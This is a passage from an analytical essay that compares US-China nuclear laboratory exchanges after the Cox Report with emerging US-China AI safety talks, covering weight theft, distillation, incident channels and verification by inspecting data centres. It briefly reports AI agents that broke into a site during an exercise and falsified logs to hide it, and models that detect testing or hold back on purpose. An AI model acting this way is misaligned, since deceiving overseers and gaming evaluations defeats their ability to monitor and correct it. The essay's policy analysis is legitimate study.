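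The Cox Committee mostly argued that visits gave Chinese scientists the opportunity to meet American scientists and identify people worth pursuing. The questions put to Wen Ho Lee in his hotel room show that this danger was real in the looser contacts of the 1980s. The intelligence agencies said that they could not separate what China had learned by spying from what it had learned from conversations, conferences, publications and its own research. Someone in the programme may therefore have said too much, but nobody has identified a secret lost that way.

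### Risks, benefits and high fences

The Cox Committee was right to complain that the government had never definitively weighed the risks of scientific exchanges and foreign visitors against their benefits. GAO had criticised the visitor controls for more than a decade, while the laboratories insisted that both sides gained. The Jeremiah panel also wanted an assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China and Russia, which it said could be valuable for weapons safety, command and control, and nonproliferation. According to Hecker, Washington ignored this advice.

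A proper assessment would have had to estimate what each side learned from the contacts that it would not have learned anyway. American gains would include the names of Chinese weapons scientists and a rare view of their laboratories. An agency might not have wanted to publish such an estimate, since many of the American gains were intelligence. But without one, supporters of the exchanges could cite only their own experience, and critics could assume the worst about what China had learned.

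Panofsky wanted to build very high fences around the few most important secrets and guard less of everything else. He noted in the volume by Johnston and colleagues that the Energy Department held more than 200 million pages of classified documents. Guarding marginal or widely known information takes time away from the important secrets and gets scientists used to rules that seem pointless. He accepted that no fence could stop a cleared person who wanted to give information away, since much of it is in people's heads. The government therefore had to choose those people carefully and trust them.

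Deciding what to put inside the fence is difficult. Lee's codes were in a middle category because reviewing every line of such large files would have been impractical, and in court the two sides disagreed about whether the codes were the "crown jewels" or almost entirely public. High fences also don't protect the knowledge Hecker thinks China wanted most, which was how a good laboratory works. Still, Panofsky's approach would have focused attention on files like Lee's, which the department had left poorly protected while it argued about visitors.

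### What Washington changed

Congress had already restricted cooperation with China before the scandal. A law for the 1997 fiscal year barred the Energy Department from funding work with China related to nuclear weapons, including their safety and the controls on their use. Two years later, Congress made permanent a related ban on cooperation in maintaining weapons without testing. So even before the Cox Report, an American engineer could not have used department money to visit Mianyang and discuss one-point safety.

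In October 1999 Congress required background checks on foreign visitors to the Energy Department's laboratories. It also suspended visits by citizens of sensitive countries until the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the department's counterintelligence office had certified the security arrangements. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, could grant exceptions and said in December that he would begin doing so. The House had rejected a flat two-year ban on such visits by 266 votes to 159. The department asked for $31.2 million for counterintelligence, four times what it had spent two years earlier. Its employees with security clearances had to report continuing contacts with people from sensitive countries. Congress also created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the department, to run the weapons programme.

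Richardson at first considered polygraphs for more than 5,000 employees, then reduced the number to about 800. In a group that size, a test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people would flag about 40 honest employees. If the group included one spy, anyone who failed would have only about a 2 percent chance of being that spy. Wen Ho Lee's case also cast doubt on the test. His examiners told him in December 1998 that he had passed, but the department later changed the result to "incomplete", and the FBI then decided that he had failed.

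Chinese American scientists suffered most from the suspicion. The suspects in all three publicly known laboratory cases were born in Taiwan. Lee said the government had made him a scapegoat because he was the only Asian American in his division. Richardson set up a task force against racial profiling, and both houses of Congress passed resolutions against prejudice or discrimination. Three national academies wrote to the attorney general that Lee appeared to be a victim of unjust treatment. Panofsky warned that suspicion of Asian staff would hurt the laboratories, which already found it difficult to recruit talented scientists.

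US counterintelligence also had security problems. In 2003 the authorities arrested James Smith, who had run the FBI's China work in Los Angeles, and Katrina Leung, a businesswoman whom the FBI had paid $1.7 million for information about China. They had been having an affair, and investigators found FBI papers at her house. Smith pleaded guilty to concealing the affair. A judge dismissed the charges against Leung over the papers, and she later admitted making false statements and a tax offence. Leung had also been involved with another former FBI agent, who had led the Livermore neutron bomb investigation and later worked in counterintelligence at the laboratory. He resigned, though Livermore said it had no information that any of its secrets had leaked. The FBI had to reassess its China cases since 1991, including those of both Lees.

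### General Qian's two conditions

After the Cox Report, American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact with China's weapons scientists, and Beijing ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. CAEP kept working with the Russian weapons laboratories, as it had since the early 1990s, so it could still learn from an experienced nuclear power. The Americans, however, lost one of their few ways to learn about CAEP.

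By late 2003 relations between the two governments were good, and Linton Brooks, the head of the American weapons programme, wrote that his department was willing to resume cooperation. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker in Beijing that he wanted this too. But General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of developing and manufacturing China's nuclear weapons, insisted on another letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

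Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006. He could persuade other officials that the cooperation had been legal, but because of the Cox Report they could not accept that the United States had benefited from it. Eventually he told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it. He might have found it easier if the government had carried out the assessment that both Cox and Jeremiah had wanted, because he could have cited its findings.

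Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had hurt him and Qian personally. Most Chinese knew little about their country's weapons programme, and many believed the American accusation that it depended on stolen secrets. Some of the programme's pioneers found that even their friends and relatives believed it. The government held a gala to give the pioneers medals. Hecker heard all this from the people concerned, who had good reason to stress the insult, but it explains why a general would delay a useful programme over one sentence.

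Hecker also had a stake in the question. According to press reports, in August 1999 Richardson singled out three people for discipline over the Los Alamos investigation, including Hecker. Even so, his account of Qian's conditions is detailed and plausible.

Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration accepted the conditions in writing, although Obama, as a candidate, had supported laboratory exchanges. Hu had already told Hecker in 2004 that any future work would not follow the lab-to-lab model and that government officials would play a key role. Chinese participants were later told not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

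### What survived

Most of the later work was civilian. In May 2005 Los Alamos led a demonstration of nuclear security technology at CIAE, the civilian institute that had hosted the 1998 demonstration. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the venues, and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had at first regarded nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem. Several visits and discussions of the 2001 attacks on the United States persuaded them to take it more seriously.

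In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. It trains people from China and other countries in the region to protect and account for nuclear material. A centre like this needs much less counterintelligence than a visit to a weapons site, because both sides can teach the methods without showing each other their stocks.

Unofficial talks continued. The National Academy's committee kept meeting its Chinese counterpart, and Hecker, who moved to Stanford in 2005, organised workshops with help from private foundations. Analysts from IAPCM worked with American specialists, some from Sandia, on how to plan for nuclear terrorism and trace the origin of nuclear material. Both sides brought younger people. They also discussed North Korea. Hecker could describe its nuclear sites, which the Chinese mostly had not visited, and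 they could compare what he had seen with the early years of their own programme. Neither side had to discuss its own country's weapons, and both told their governments what they had learned.

The early workshops took place in both countries. After 2013 the Chinese participants faced severe limits on foreign travel, presumably imposed by their own government, and most meetings moved to Stanford's centre at Peking University, though a few senior Chinese could still visit California. Meeting in China kept the talks going, but fewer Chinese scientists saw the United States, and the talks depended on the Americans being able to enter China. The pandemic then interrupted the work. Brad Roberts of Livermore, who reviewed several unofficial nuclear dialogues with China in 2020, concluded that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and doctrines without changing policy much.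 Hecker wrote in 2026 that technical cooperation on nuclear matters had almost disappeared.

### "Containment Breach"

In December 2025 another congressional investigation accused the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research. *Containment Breach*, which the House Select Committee on China wrote with the House intelligence committee, dealt mainly with openly published science. In its summary, *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), the select committee counted about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had the department's support and involved research ties with Chinese organisations. More than 730 of the department's awards and contracts had contributed to these papers. Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press reported that some of the Chinese partners were on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Chinese embassy accused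 the committee of smearing China for political purposes.

Hecker thinks this sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report. He replies that China has already caught up in much of science and technology. He says the United States should protect the fields where it still leads, but that it needs to outrun China more than slow it down.

He is right that a count of joint papers doesn't show what China gained from them, or what American scientists gained in return. But his reply doesn't settle whether the department should pay for research with institutes that serve the Chinese military. The Cox Committee alleged that China stole secrets, which the government was already trying to prevent, whereas much of this research was legal and public, so stopping it would mean restricting open science. A bill to do so from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, passed the House in 2025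 but, as Klepper and Tang reported, was left out of the annual defence policy act.

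## What carries over to US-China talks on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) was first on the agenda of a US-China summit in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed, and most discussions were between private experts. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial (Track 2) dialogues between China and the West.

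The two governments resumed talks on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. On 25 September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They agreed on less than it seemed, even in terminology. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

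Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi more loosely, as wanting AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 1962 an American and a Soviet official remembered different numbers of inspections from the same conversation, and the US and China could likewise end up disagreeing about what Trump and Xi agreed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

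The two sides set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. They have apparently published no security rules for it.

### What there is to steal

The most valuable secret in AI is usually a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can also train away its refusals to help with dangerous tasks. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about two and a quarter hours. The thief could then use the model straight away, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still has to make the plutonium and build the bomb.

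Companies also guard their training methods, some of which can be explained in a few words. According to Bucknall and colleagues, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A researcher could reveal a trick like that when answering a friendly question, without any document going missing.

Test results are sensitive because they show what a model can do and where it fails. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe two dangers of unofficial talks. One is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant accidentally reveals how advanced his side's systems are. The other is "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems. The test questions can be secret too. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers need to know the right answers, which in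 the United States may be Restricted Data. Details of a model's safeguards, like the wiring of a bomb's lock, are secret because they show how to bypass the protection.

Private companies own most of these secrets. American law makes a weapon design secret from the moment someone originates it, but a company can largely decide whether to publish or sell a training method and how carefully to guard it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. This partly reverses the Cold War situation, when the closed state had the most to lose from visitors. Chinese developers still hide their newest methods and training data, and the Chinese military presumably hides nearly everything it does with AI.

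### Pressure on researchers and companies

The most common accusation of copying concerns "distillation", which requires no visit. A developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The accusers are commercial rivals of the accused, and outsiders have trouble separating what the Chinese models gained this way from what their developers worked out themselves, the same difficulty experts had with Chinese warheads.

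China worries about losing people as well as secrets. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, much as American weapons scientists did in the 1990s.

The US government has targeted Chinese students, software and access to chips. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields or with Communist Party ties. Two weeks later Trump listed access for Chinese students among the terms of a trade truce. In October 2026 the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*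 (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The following month the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips through data centres abroad. Congress was still arguing over the joint research that *Containment Breach* had attacked.

A scandal shortly before the Shenzhen meeting added to the suspicion. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman in the chip trade. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes her as a suspected Chinese agent and says the US government is investigating her over possible chip smuggling. These are allegations, and the smuggling allegation concerns hardware rather than secrets. Trump said he had not raised the matter with Xi. In 1999 an espionage scandal ended the laboratory programme, although nobody had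 shown that the programme caused the scandal. The AI talks had the advantage of support from both presidents.

### Which safety research rivals could share

The 22 authors of the study by Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety research rival states could work on together. Governments already publish general advice for scientists with foreign partners, such as checking a colleague's employer against sanctions lists and export control rules. The study argues that this advice says too little about particular technologies. It proposes four questions about any joint AI project:

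- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways?
- Could it help the rival catch up?
- Could it expose other national secrets?
- Could it give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

The study rates four areas of research against these questions.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do damage |
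|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the most suitable for cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know, though this also means neither side learns much from them. Verification is also suitable because it confirms a claim one party has already made, for example about how much computing a training run used. The study compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Shared computers are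 less suitable because a partner could use them to build something dangerous. Evaluations are also less suitable because a good tester knows how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the study doesn't weigh them against the benefits of each kind of work. None of the authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so Chinese officials might rate the areas differently. The good rating for verification applies to research on methods. Using those methods is riskier because, according to the study, inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware and its weaknesses. Similarly, discussing shock-wave cables in Geneva carried much less intelligence risk than lowering one beside a live nuclear bomb.

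The governments have started with an easy subject, since an incident channel is mainly a protocol. Their next subject may be harder. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparing when models should be tested and by whom would still be discussing a protocol, but showing each other how to test a model's skill at hacking would be close to teaching each other to hack.

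### Safety talks inside trade talks

The AI dialogue does not follow Yang Fujia's advice of "no mixing", because it is part of the trade consultations. China's commerce ministry confirmed this in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue's September session. Mint reports that Bessent's department helped write the November restrictions on renting chips, so the main American official discussing AI risks with China also helps limit China's AI industry.

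This arrangement has advantages, since the trade officials meet often, can reach both presidents quickly and have already learned to work with each other. But an argument about tariffs or chips can easily take over the meeting. An article in China-US Focus says that official AI talks tend to stall on American technology restrictions. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A warning channel is most useful when relations are bad, which is when a trade mechanism is least likely to be working.

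Treasury officials also can't explain how a model got out of control. In the nuclear talks, each government could send people from its own weapons programme. In AI, the people who could explain it work for companies, which may not want to tell even their own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other and assign technical staff to do it.

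#### What a warning gives away

In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. To be believed, it might have had to hand over the logs, which would have revealed how capable the agents were and perhaps how OpenAI's security had failed. Yet the falsified logs would have been poor evidence. If the Chinese had noticed the break-in first and complained, they would have revealed how well they monitor their networks, much as the Soviets revealed their monitoring ability in 1958 when they listed the American nuclear tests they had detected.

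The American idea at Geneva in 1958 was to go only as far into a sensitive subject as the Soviets already had. That can't work for a warning, because one side has to speak first. A short form agreed in advance would work better. It could give the time, the systems affected, whether the developer had stopped the agents and whom to call, and leave out how the agents got in. Beijing seems to be considering something similar. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report.

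A government receiving a form that reports an accident would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack could report it as an accident. The more readily the other side accepts such reports, the more useful that lie becomes. The channel can still help in the common case where an incident surprises both governments and neither wants a fight.

#### Unofficial talks

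Private experts have done much of the preparatory work for these talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security whose members worked discreetly, partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The National Academy's arms control committee followed nearly the same practice. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and sets aside subjects that are too sensitive. Working from published documents is good protection because participants can discuss them without revealing anything new.

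Suitable participants are harder to find for talks on AI than for talks on arms control. The committee's American members were used to keeping secrets, but a company researcher may know many secrets without ever having had a security briefing. A retired professor is a safer choice but may be out of date, because the field changes so fast.

### Screening accounts as well as people

Background checks before meetings can easily be used for AI talks, but they will have the same faults. A clean result means as little for an engineer at a Chinese AI company as it did for a Chinese physicist. Briefings and debriefings are probably more useful, as is a list of subjects to avoid. The Energy Department's experience suggests, however, that hosts should not decide whether their own work is on that list.

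Formal meetings are a tiny part of the contact between the two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The laboratory programme of the 1990s was limited in the same way, because most Chinese visitors did not come through it.

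A rival can now also benefit from American technology without sending anyone to an American laboratory. It can distill a model through customer accounts and train its own on rented chips, which may be in a third country. The closest equivalent to checking visitors is therefore checking customers, which the November rule on renting chips partly does. Like the old visitor controls, such checks are easy to evade, because a barred customer can open an account in another name. But unlike the old laboratories, companies can record everything a customer asks and look for patterns later.

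Suspicion also does more harm than it did in 1999. Panofsky's warning that distrust of Asian staff would hurt the weapons laboratories applies at least as strongly to American AI companies, which employ many researchers born in China.

### Inspecting a data centre

Several researchers have proposed that states verify AI agreements by monitoring hardware, as inspectors did at missile factories. Advanced models need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for them. The inspectors at Votkinsk also relied on physical inspection while they waited for their X-ray machine.

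Counting chips limits what a site can do without showing anyone what it is doing. Suppose an agreement requires outside tests for any model that takes more than 10^27 calculations to train, and that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second. At full speed the site would need

10^27 / (100,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. No training run above the limit could finish there any sooner, whatever the software. An inspector could establish this from the number and type of chips, and the host could keep its code and data to itself.

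The limit weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years the same site could produce an equally capable model in about two weeks, using an eighth of the permitted amount. A ban on missiles above a certain range doesn't weaken this way. The inspector at Votkinsk could also be sure that no missile left except through the gate, whereas someone can send a model out over a network. And a company can split a training run between several sites, some of them in countries that never signed the agreement.

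*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing has worked before, when a man who had worked at Biopreparat told Western governments what it was doing. The study also notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections on suspicion of cheating, and that no state has ever requested one.

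Monitoring devices again raise the dispute over certification and authentication. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults in them. Nuclear engineers could seldom do this, but it might work fairly well for software. Chips are harder to check because outsiders can't download and inspect them.

Managed access would be harder in a data centre than in a missile plant. A tarpaulin can cover a missile, but a data centre that trains a chatbot looks much like one that trains a military system, just as a vaccine factory can look like a germ weapons plant. An inspector who walks round either kind of data centre also learns about its locks, cables and guards, which would help anyone planning to steal the model's weights.

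### Tests that reveal only one result

The AI equivalent of an information barrier would be a sealed computer that runs an agreed test on a secret model and shows only whether the model passed. The developer wants to protect the weights, and the tester wants to protect the questions, because they may be secret and because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private.

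Inspectors could identify a model by a short fingerprint, called a hash, instead of a template that the host would not dare let them keep. A standard program computes the hash from the model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can work back from it to the weights. An inspector could record the hash during the test and check later that the company was running the same model. But changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so the method can't distinguish a trivial update from a dangerous new ability. It also can't detect copies stored elsewhere. Unlike a warhead dismantled in front of inspectors, a model deleted in front of them could still exist as another copy.

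The test itself is the weakest part. Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model may also do badly because it lacks an ability, because the tester asked in the wrong way, or because its developer trained it to hold back. The host's inspector therefore can't take a low score as proof that a model is harmless, although a high score is fairly good evidence that it is capable. Such tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, and most agreements would need to rule dangers out.

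Cryptographers have made some progress towards proving that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing its weights, using the same zero-knowledge idea that others applied to warheads. It is unclear whether officials would rely on such a proof. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* says that methods for sharing sensitive data help only if governments trust them. Governments have not yet trusted an information barrier with a warhead, which is much simpler to measure than a model.

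### Sharing safeguards

The best argument for helping a rival with AI safety is that an accident on the other side could hurt everybody. Kennedy's officials accepted the same argument for coded locks. It may be stronger for AI, because a bomb that went off by mistake at a Soviet base would mostly have killed Soviet citizens, while a runaway agent can reach foreign computers in seconds. Bucknall and colleagues say that a state might share a reliable way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as this gave away no sensitive information.

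But some AI safety methods also make a model more useful, whereas a coded lock didn't make a bomb more powerful. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers so that the models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A model that follows instructions is also a better product and a better assistant for a weapons designer. Sharing such a method may therefore both reduce the chance of an accident and help a rival catch up. Better safeguards will probably also lead developers to put their models to more uses, including risky ones, just as coded locks made it easier to disperse weapons.

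Jeffrey Ding argues that complex systems are hard to share without close contact. That argument needs some adjustment for AI, because complicated tools can be shared as files. Anyone can download Inspect, a set of testing tools developed by Britain's AI safety institute, so Chinese engineers can install it without either side travelling. Knowing which tests to trust, or how to run a company so that people report problems, still takes experience, which is harder to share in a file.

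Publication is the easiest way to share many safety methods because it avoids visits, escorts and arguments about who gained more. It doesn't suit safeguards that stop working once an attacker understands them, and it doesn't guarantee that the rival will use what it reads. If a Chinese company adopted an American safeguard and then released the model's weights, anyone could remove the safeguard.

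### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys AI governance proposals that borrow from nuclear arms treaties and international agencies. Critics object that this borrowing hides what made nuclear agreements possible.

One objection is about measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. Nothing comparable can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers have made some progress in understanding what happens inside a model, but experts disagree on how far to trust the results. This is a serious problem for any treaty that limits what models can do. It matters less for one that limits chips or computing, and hardly at all for a warning channel, which needs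 no measurement.

Another objection is that the competition is at the wrong stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder, VOA reports. He thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The nuclear record mostly supports them. American and Soviet scientists had many good ideas years before their leaders wanted a deal, and China has never accepted limits on its own arsenal comparable to those in the US-Soviet treaties.

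Yet both men saw some use in talking. McGuire thought dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence, and Chan said Trump's belief in an American lead made him freer to allow it. They objected to expecting a treaty, but most of the controls in the nuclear exchanges did not depend on one. The Americans who met Chinese weapons scientists in Beijing in 1988 had no agreement to verify, but they still needed briefings, a rule about publicity and a clear idea of what they could say.

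Some Americans object to cooperation itself. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, any exchange that helps China catch up makes the United States less safe, even if it prevents some accidents. This is a good reason to keep training methods and the more sensitive tests out of the talks, but the two countries can still agree on what counts as an incident, since a definition doesn't improve anyone's model.

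AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, and this is probably the hardest difference to deal with. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests got a verification protocol only after 16 years, but the bombs it covered worked in much the same way throughout. Developers replace their best AI models within months. If engineers took ten years to agree on an inspection method, as they did with information barriers, the systems it was meant to check would be long gone. Officials who want to use the nuclear experience will need to pick the parts that both sides can set up quickly and write agreements that they can revise without starting again.
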